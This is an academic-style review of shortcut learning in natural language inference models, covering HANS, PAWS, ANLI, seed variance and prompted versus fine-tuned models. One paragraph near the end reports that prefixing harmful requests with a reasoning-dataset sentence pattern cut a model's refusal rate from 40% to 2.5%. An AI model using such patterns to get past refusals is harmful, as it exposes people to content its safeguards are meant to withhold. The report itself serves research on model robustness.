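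The study can't show that missing knowledge is rare, because Warstadt and colleagues left out several features that their models didn't represent. For example, only the original RoBERTa could learn to spot sentences that contain two words with opposite meanings. They also point out that NLI depends on a combination of grammar, word meaning and world knowledge, which probably takes more text to learn than any feature they tested.

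### How easily a model can extract a feature

"Present" and "missing" are the ends of a scale, and Lovering and colleagues measured where a feature lies on it. They used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the sentences. The labels go out in blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts each new one:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = -\sum_{k} \log_2 p_{k}(\text{labels in block } k \mid \text{sentences in block } k),$$

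where p_k comes from the classifier trained on blocks 1 to k − 1. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts the labels well and the total stays small. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) then compares a shortcut s with the valid feature t. It is above 1 when the valid feature is easier to extract.

On the number sequences from the study by Jha and colleagues, encoding the labels took about 290 bits for "contains a 1" and 242,000 bits for "contains two equal neighbours". Simply listing all 200,000 labels would have taken 200,000 bits, so the network's predictions of the second feature from limited data were worse than giving both labels equal probability. This fits the earlier finding that a handful of counterexamples was enough for the easy rule, while very large numbers were often not enough for the hard one.

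Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because the negation is in the wrong place for "ever". The shortcut is to accept any sentence with a negation. They tested 20 such pairs of a valid feature and a shortcut, and for each pair they looked for the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data that gave a nearly perfect score.

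The easier the valid feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the valid feature was the easier one, T5 learned it even without counterexamples in the training data.

BERT and T5 could learn all 20 valid features when no shortcut was available, so they failed here because they did not use features they could learn. An LSTM with pretrained word vectors could learn only 11 of the 20, so missing knowledge explains part of its failure.

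The correlation is less surprising than it looks, however, because the test of extractability is close to what a model has to do when it learns from counterexamples in fine-tuning. To measure how extractable a valid feature was, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model to tell counterexamples from examples with both features. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

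If extractability matters, it could explain the failures on HANS. Checking whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words is much easier than comparing the roles those words play in the two sentences. A model may have the information needed for both and still rely on overlap, because overlap is easier to extract and gives the right answer in about 90% of the cases where it applies.

### Models that do better before fine-tuning

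If pretraining provides the knowledge and fine-tuning fails to use it, a pretrained model might do better on counterexamples before it sees any labelled pairs than after. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this with the larger RoBERTa in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They turned each pair into a fill-in-the-blank question, as Rajaee and colleagues did with BERT, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned". This format needs no new output layer, so the model can answer without fine-tuning.

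They then fine-tuned the model on up to 512 examples per label. The table shows median accuracy over five random samples of training data. The comparisons in the last column are the sentences about cats and dogs from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, which are used to test models trained on SNLI.

| RoBERTa | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
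| Fine-tuned with the prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Same, with weights kept close to their pretrained values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Same, with the lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

As the model improved on ordinary pairs, it got worse on the challenge sets. Among HANS pairs that target lexical overlap, its accuracy rose to 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar drop for BERT.

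A model's score before fine-tuning can mislead. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022) reports that BERT and RoBERTa tend to give every example the same label before fine-tuning. This tendency can't explain the 62.6% on HANS, where giving every pair the same label scores 50%. If E and N are the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs, then E + N − 100% measures how well a model tells them apart, whatever its preferred answer. This measure fell from about 25 points to 10, so the model lost some of its already limited ability to separate the two kinds of pair. The F1 score on PAWS also fell, from 51.8 to 29.6, but that result is harder to interpret because the two classes differ in size.

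Utama and colleagues see this as forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what pretraining had taught. To limit it, they added a penalty for moving each weight θ away from its pretrained value θ*:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2.$$

The penalty recovered about 70% of the loss on HANS and about a third on the comparisons, but lowered scores by 1.6 points on MNLI and half a point on SNLI. Overwriting may therefore be part of the problem. But the penalty also keeps the model from fitting the training data, including the shortcut, as closely, so the recovery doesn't prove that knowledge had been erased.

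A model can also follow the shortcut without any change to its weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 on prompts whose solved examples fitted more than one rule. On MNLI, the original GPT-3 tended to follow features such as word overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended towards entailment. Forgetting can't have caused the original model's reliance on these features, since the prompt didn't overwrite anything.

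The drop in HANS accuracy after training on a small set doesn't seem to be permanent either. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs, the largest that Utama and colleagues used, would contain about three strict counterexamples to word overlap. Tu and colleagues trained the same size of RoBERTa on all of MNLI, which has 727 such pairs, and it reached 77.1% on HANS, well above the 62.6% it scores without fine-tuning. The training methods differed, but the two results suggest that accuracy on HANS falls at first and recovers once the model has been trained on enough counterexamples.

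### A hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, and only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples differed.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. But on the lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS, the runs scored anywhere from 5% to 55%. The table breaks these scores down by construction and adds those of the single BERT run in the original HANS study.

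| Non-entailed pairs | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 25% | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

So the 0% on subject-object swaps, which made the contrast with agreement so striking, comes from a run at the bottom of the range. The average across runs is still poor, at 19%, but BERT doesn't always fail on these pairs.

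Every run scored between 93% and 98% on the lexical overlap pairs that are entailed, so the runs with high scores weren't just rejecting more pairs. Missing knowledge can't easily explain why the same pretrained weights and training pairs led to 0% in one run and 66% in another. More likely, the pretrained model provides enough knowledge to learn the distinction, and small chance differences in training determine how much of it the fine-tuned model uses.

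On passives, by contrast, no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed examples right, as expected if the models lack the relevant knowledge. All runs also did badly on some other constructions. The best run scored 5% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". But a uniform failure could also occur because nothing in MNLI leads a model to use its knowledge of passives. The data augmentation results suggest that passives are harder, since training on inverted sentences solved the swaps but barely helped with passives. The same model may therefore lack knowledge of some constructions and fail to use its knowledge of others.

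The shortcut also seems to cause some of the errors that all the runs make on natural text. Of MNLI's 9,815 development pairs, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. In one of the 526, the premise is about a man who leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two names. Some of the others have doubtful labels or require outside knowledge.

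### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for structure in the differences between these 100 runs. A model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss at each point is like the height of a landscape. To see whether two trained models lie in the same valley, one can walk in a straight line between their weights, θ_A and θ_B, and check whether the loss rises along the way. The height of the barrier is

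$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and used these distances to sort the models into two groups. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the grouping did not use HANS.

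| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on lexical overlap counterexamples | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those counterexamples | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The smaller group behaved more like models that ignore word order.

The split explains only about 29% of the total variance. The smaller group contains 12% of the runs and the group averages differ by 20.5 points, so the variance between the groups is 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5² ≈ 44. The variance within the groups averages about 108. Even in the larger group, a run could do very well or very badly on the counterexamples.

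The constituent counterexamples gave the opposite result. Models that did well on them tended to belong to the smaller group, which was worse at lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these models avoid the constituent shortcut because they have not learned which words form a unit, which would mean that a higher score on this part of HANS can reflect weaker knowledge of grammar.

The same method also split the paraphrase models into two groups, but their average F1 scores on PAWS-QQP were 43.6% and 42.4%. Scores on ordinary QQP pairs separated the groups more clearly, so the difference between them may have little to do with word order. Juneja and colleagues followed these models during fine-tuning. Some borderline models moved from the smaller group into the larger one, but those well inside the smaller group stayed there, so their problem wasn't that training had stopped too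 early.

RoBERTa models did not form clear groups on MNLI, and they did better than BERT on the lexical overlap counterexamples. This is consistent with the idea that better pretraining makes results depend less on chance, but RoBERTa's scores still varied.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked where in the network the runs diverge. From the 100 runs, they took the ten that did best on lexical overlap and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one run to the late layers of another. When the join was within about the first three-quarters of the network, the combined models lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. When the join came later, combining a good run with a bad one lowered accuracy, while combining two good or two bad ones did not.

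Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar, generally useful features and that only the final layers determine whether a model uses grammar or the shortcut. If they are right, the runs that rely on the shortcut contain knowledge of grammar that they don't use. However, they tested the combined models on MNLI, where the shortcut usually works, so early layers that had lost the information about roles might have passed too. A stronger test would put the early layers of a run that does poorly on HANS under the late layers of one that does well, then measure the combined model's accuracy on HANS.

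### What a single run can show

The spread between runs matters most for comparisons of two models or two training methods. If scores have a standard deviation σ and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

For subject-object swaps, σ is 17 points. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 24 points, so a gain of 20 points could easily be luck. Five runs per method would reduce the standard error to 11 points, and about 64 would reduce it to 3.

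Overall HANS accuracy varies much less between runs than accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples, because it averages that part with five more stable ones. If the six parts vary independently, the published figures imply a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The overall score can hide large differences between runs, since a 12-point change on the lexical overlap counterexamples moves it by just 2 points.

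The original HANS study used only one run of BERT, but its main result holds up well. In all 100 later runs, accuracy was at most 14% on the subsequence counterexamples and 24% on the constituent ones. The order of accuracy across the lexical overlap constructions was also much the same in the original run as in the later averages, although the original scores were all lower. A single run can't establish the accuracy for a given construction or a modest difference between two methods.

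All 100 runs also start from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that repeating the pretraining would have increased the variation. Researchers rarely repeat it because it is expensive. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, each pretrained with different random starting weights and a different order of text. Pretraining each version took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's cloud processors.

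On most GLUE tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new versions. On QQP it beat all of them, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it did worse. Small differences in the training setup may explain some of this, but a result for the released BERT doesn't necessarily hold for BERT-style pretraining in general.

Sellam and colleagues therefore distinguish claims about one set of weights from claims about the procedure that produced them. To support the second kind, they propose a version of the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling. Their version repeatedly draws random samples of pretraining runs and test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and examples.

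More fine-tuning runs can't replace more pretraining runs. Suppose pretraining contributes a variance of σ_p² to a score and fine-tuning contributes σ_f². With P pretrained models and F fine-tuning runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{PF}.$$

Raising F to 100 nearly removes the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The 100 runs on HANS therefore provide a lot of evidence about fine-tuning one particular BERT, but little about whether another BERT would have failed on passives. The same limit applies to the finding that RoBERTa comes to prefer grammar after about 30 billion words, because Warstadt and colleagues had only one model with that much pretraining.

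## Do large generative models fail on the same test sets?

When large generative models answer from a prompt, they make far fewer of these mistakes than BERT did, though they still struggle with PAWS and the later rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI). After fine-tuning on ordinary inference pairs, some of them again label more than half of the HANS counterexamples as entailments.

A generative model writes text one token at a time. Users can prompt it with an instruction alone or add a few solved examples, which is called in-context learning. Developers can also fine-tune it, and only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Early comparisons often varied both the model's size and how it was used. For example, some compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was given examples in the prompt, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has about 350 million. Such comparisons can't show whether size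 or prompting caused the difference in results.

### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share the same pretraining text. Each model received 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The test was the lexical overlap part of HANS, where chance accuracy is 50%. The table shows how many points higher the average HANS accuracy was after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt.

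| Model size | RTE examples | MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Larger models did better with both methods, prompting with examples and fine-tuning. With prompting, most models stayed close to chance, and on MNLI even the largest did well in only 4 of 10 runs. Fine-tuned models began to improve at smaller sizes, but the best averages were only about 60% to 64%.

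Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting for the 30-billion-parameter model. The table doesn't support this, because it uses the version of each fine-tuned model with the best ordinary accuracy, and the advantage seems to depend on choosing the version with the best HANS accuracy instead. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 challenge examples were enough to choose that version.

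Extra training data improved the smallest models only on ordinary pairs, but it improved the larger ones on HANS too. This may explain why Utama, Moosavi and colleagues saw RoBERTa get worse on HANS as they added examples. The paraphrase results are less useful, because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer, even on QQP.

### Scores from a prompt

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested newer models with eight solved examples in the prompt. They also tried a prompt in which each solved example included arguments, written by GPT-4o, for every possible label. The model then had to write such arguments for the new pair before choosing a label. Each cell shows percent accuracy with plain examples, then with arguments, averaged over four samples of examples and test pairs.

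| Model | HANS | ANLI, average of three rounds | PAWS | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 → 89 | 64 → 71 | 65 → 71 | 91 → 90 | 84 → 79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87 → 88 | 68 → 70 | 65 → 70 | 90 → 83 | 83 → 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73 → 85 | 64 → 69 | 58 → 66 | 87 → 84 | 81 → 82 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 81 → 84 | 64 → 67 | 69 → 76 | 85 → 80 | 81 → 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 75 → 82 | 52 → 55 | 49 → 42 | 60 → 66 | 74 → 74 |

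GPT-4o's 88% on HANS means it got at least 76% of the non-entailed pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the entailed ones. The first BERT got 12% of the non-entailed pairs right. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with plain examples, the same minimum is only 46%, so a large model can still make many of the old errors.

The PAWS scores are less impressive. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72% on the Quora part of PAWS and about 56% on the Wikipedia part. The solved examples came from QQP, and if the test pairs also came from the Quora part, only Phi-4 with arguments beat the Quora baseline. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better.

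Most of GPT-4o's gain on ANLI came from reasoning in writing. Telling it to think step by step raised its average score from 64.4% to 68.8%, and using arguments for every label raised it to 70.9%. The two-point difference between the methods is hard to distinguish from chance, because the step-by-step scores varied by up to 4 points between samples.

The generated arguments often lowered accuracy on SNLI and QQP, the two ordinary datasets. Honda and Oka suggest that the arguments depart from the patterns in the data, which a model can otherwise copy from the examples. Some of the apparent errors in their ANLI results are debatable. In one case, GPT-4o inferred that a film was not in English from its Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, but the official label was different.

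### Newer models on Adversarial NLI

Scores from 2026 are easier to find for ANLI than for HANS or PAWS. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight generative models on ANLI in November 2026, without examples in the prompt. Average accuracy over the three rounds ranged from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering. Among the models that answered directly, Qwen3.8-27B scored highest, at 75.2%. The larger RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on ANLI scored 56.1% in the same study.

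Grok's lead is consistent with GPT-4o's gain when it reasoned in writing. But the lead doesn't prove that reasoning helps, because Grok differs from the other models in many ways and answered only the first 400 pairs of each task.

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, compare the effects of model size and prompt examples more cleanly. They tested two sizes of each of three model families on ANLI's third round. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each cell shows the score with no examples and the best score with examples.

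| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion parameters) | 47.0 → 53.2 | 60.5 → 64.1 |
| Phi-4 (mini and full size) | 45.5 → 50.4 | 61.5 → 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters) | 46.5 → 51.9 | 60.0 → 66.8 |

In every family, the larger model without examples beat the smaller one with the best examples by 7 to 11 points. Examples added 2 to 7 points, which is probably an overestimate because Perez and colleagues report results for the best of many prompts. Similarly, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 10 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version, while five examples improved either model by at most 4 points on any round.

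However, *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that ANLI was challenging even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On ordinary pairs, small specialised models can still outperform larger ones. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), T5 scored 11 points higher on MNLI than Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning can lead to the old failures

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 MNLI pairs. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so their MNLI scores aren't comparable with the three-label scores above.

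| Model and training | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with contrasting rules | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with contrasting rules | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

This pattern is typical of a model that relies on word overlap. The smaller RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, got about half of the counterexamples right after Tu and colleagues trained it on all of MNLI. A random sample of 1,000 MNLI pairs would contain only about two strict counterexamples to the shortcut, so fine-tuning gave these larger models little evidence against it. There are no HANS scores for the same models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning created the problem or failed to remove it.

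The "contrasting rules" method states the shortcut in words and trains against it. One rule tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences, and the other tells it to answer "entailment" when the words match. The loss is

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_{+} - \gamma L_{-}),$$

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss with the good rule in the prompt, and L₋ is the loss with the bad one. Training therefore makes the correct answer more likely under the good rule and less likely under the bad one. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose by 5 to 8 points, although the test prompts contained neither rule. Training with only the good rule in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 3 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.

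Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned closed models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and measured their accuracy on eleven other inference sets before and after fine-tuning. Six of these sets count as hard: the three ANLI rounds, WANLI, a set about causes and effects, and a set about implied meanings. The five easier sets include both MNLI sets. The table shows average accuracy, and the scores before fine-tuning come from prompts with a few examples.

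| Model | SNLI | Six hard sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Larger DeBERTa, trained on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning halved GPT-4o-mini's errors on SNLI but made it worse on both the hard and the easier outside sets. Gemini lost 11 points on the hard sets and gained 2 on the easier ones. A set counted as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which may exaggerate that model's loss on the hard sets. This can't explain Gemini's larger loss, because the sorting didn't use Gemini's scores.

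The result seems to conflict with what Mosbach and colleagues found, but the models differed greatly in how well they could do the task before fine-tuning. Most of the OPT models could hardly do it from a prompt, so fine-tuning could not make them much worse. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini could already do it, and fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs based on photo captions may have taught them patterns specific to SNLI.

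Even after fine-tuning, both models scored well above DeBERTa on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. That conclusion is reasonable for the hard sets, but GPT-4o-mini had no real advantage on the easier ones. DeBERTa was also trained on 55 times as many SNLI pairs, which may have made it more specialized to that dataset. The closed models may have been trained on some of the test sets, since common instruction-tuning mixtures include ANLI.

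### Which training data reduced the loss?

To limit the damage, the same team replaced some of the training pairs. Pairs that the model had misclassified didn't help, as described earlier. These are the results of other replacements for GPT-4o-mini:

| Replacement pairs | Six hard sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| SNLI pairs on which the model was least certain | 61.1 | 80.3 |
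| SNLI pairs that the model rated most difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Three hypotheses joined into one | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Short synthetic pairs | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Long, complex synthetic pairs | 60.9 | 82.2 |

To find the least certain pairs, the team calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels,

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y),$$

which is highest when the model considers all three equally likely. This worked better than choosing the model's errors, probably because it selected fewer wrong labels. In samples of 50 pairs, one of the researchers disagreed with the label on 54% of the misclassified pairs, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs.

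About 86% of the average gain from uncertain pairs came from the set about causes and effects, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.7%. On the three ANLI rounds, accuracy changed by +1.4, +0.5 and −0.3 points. The average gain was statistically significant over twenty runs but not over five.

The model itself generated the synthetic pairs before fine-tuning. The short pairs recovered the whole loss on the easier sets, but half of that gain came from SciTail, a set of science questions. They didn't help on the hard sets, and the team found them simpler than SNLI's own pairs.

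In the long, complex pairs, the premise had four sentences and the hypothesis depended on several parts of it. The team kept a pair only if the model gave it the same label eight times. These pairs improved GPT-4o-mini by 2 to 3 points on each ANLI round. They also raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard sets from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered the accuracy of Command R, a third closed model, from 59.5% to 58.2%.

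None of the methods recovered more than about 30% of the accuracy that either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini lost on the hard sets through fine-tuning. If accuracy on such sets matters more than accuracy on SNLI, not fine-tuning was the better choice in these experiments.

### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

Fine-tuning can also teach large models shortcuts that HANS and PAWS don't test. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied links between a subject area and a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech. In its example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question has the same pattern as the first but makes no sense.

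One study fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, always appeared in its own pattern. The models then had to complete the facts in different wordings.

| OLMo 2 | Trained wording | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Pattern from another subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 90% | 51% |
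| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but using a pattern from another area cut it roughly in half. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. The training data tied every type of fact to one pattern, so these results show that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they learn it from natural data.

The evidence for models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on prompts based on a version of SNLI, and it scored 44% with synonyms of familiar wordings and 21% with synonyms of unfamiliar ones. But they counted a wording as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, and any model sensitive to wording would do better on close variants of prompts it had already got right, whatever the cause. They also caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o trained on the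 data they took the patterns from.

The study also links the shortcut to safety. Putting an instruction from a reasoning dataset before 1,000 harmful requests lowered OLMo 2's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. A version with the same sentence pattern but synonymous words lowered the rate only to 36%, so the pattern can't be the whole explanation.

### Accuracy without the nouns

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove information that a reader would need and measure how much accuracy remains. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues showed that NLI models often predict the same label when the words of both sentences are shuffled. Pham and colleagues, and Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, found similar results on other language tasks. Talman and colleagues removed classes of words, such as nouns, and found that BERT-type models kept much of their accuracy. Almost all of this work predates instruction-following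 models.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments with recent generative models. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that remains:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c},$$

where s is accuracy and c is chance. For example, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% after the nouns were gone. Chance is 33.3%, so

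$$R = 100\cdot\frac{72.8-33.3}{87.8-33.3} \approx 72.$$

| Model | MNLI accuracy | Share kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
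| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

With nouns removed, the systems that answer directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which had the same training data, kept similar shares, even though the larger one did much better on intact ANLI pairs.

Grok was nearly as accurate on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues, but the result comes from only one model, and sampling error alone is about 6 points with 400 MNLI pairs.

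Altered sentences also push models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of MNLI pairs the same label. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all pairs before picking the label with the highest score. This correction raised DeepSeek's share on MNLI from 22% to 49%. They couldn't apply it to Mistral Large 3 or Grok, so those two may have kept more information than the table suggests.

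### Memorised answers or cues in the text?

MNLI has been online since 2017, and a model that had memorised its pairs might recognise them even without the nouns. The researchers checked for this in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the pair, the model recovered it about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
- They measured how likely two of the models found the rarest tokens in each pair. For OLMo 3 32B, the scores were highest on the first two ANLI rounds, probably because it knew the Wikipedia passages.
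- They searched OLMo 2's public pretraining data, which is similar to OLMo 3's, for 13-word sequences from the test pairs. They found 71% to 72% of the premises from those two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either dataset.

If exposure to the text in training protected accuracy, models should therefore have kept more of their accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI, but they kept less. They also kept no more accuracy on pairs whose premise appeared in the pretraining data than on other pairs. The difference was statistically reliable in only 7 of 80 comparisons, and not always in the same direction. These checks would miss reworded copies, and the training data of closed models is unknown.

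Cues in the hypotheses explain the results better. The researchers split MNLI into pairs that a simple hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the first group than on the second. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", it lost more on the first group. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo showed the same reversal, but the closed models didn't.

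### New pairs that no model had seen

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 168 pairs in MNLI's style and for 148 under instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 were pairs of sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed.

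With nouns removed but cue words left in, all eight models kept more accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on those without cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed the cue words, the order reversed in all seven models tested. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, kept 72% on the MNLI-style pairs and 47% on the others in the first test, and 49% and 71% in the second. Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new.

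The models scored 93% to 98% on the intact pairs without cues, so they could evidently draw these inferences when the known cues were absent. Their high accuracy on MNLI without nouns therefore shows that many MNLI pairs can be solved without inference, not that the models are unable to infer. A correct answer doesn't show whether a model understood the pair or relied on a cue such as "never" in the hypothesis. This flaw in the benchmark benefits both RoBERTa and the generative models.

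Most of the cue-free pairs had only one volunteer's label, and discarding every pair with a disagreement removed those most likely to be difficult. The same models scored between 51% and 78% on ANLI, so their success on the cue-free pairs doesn't extend to inference of every difficulty. It also doesn't show that a model ignores cues when they are available.
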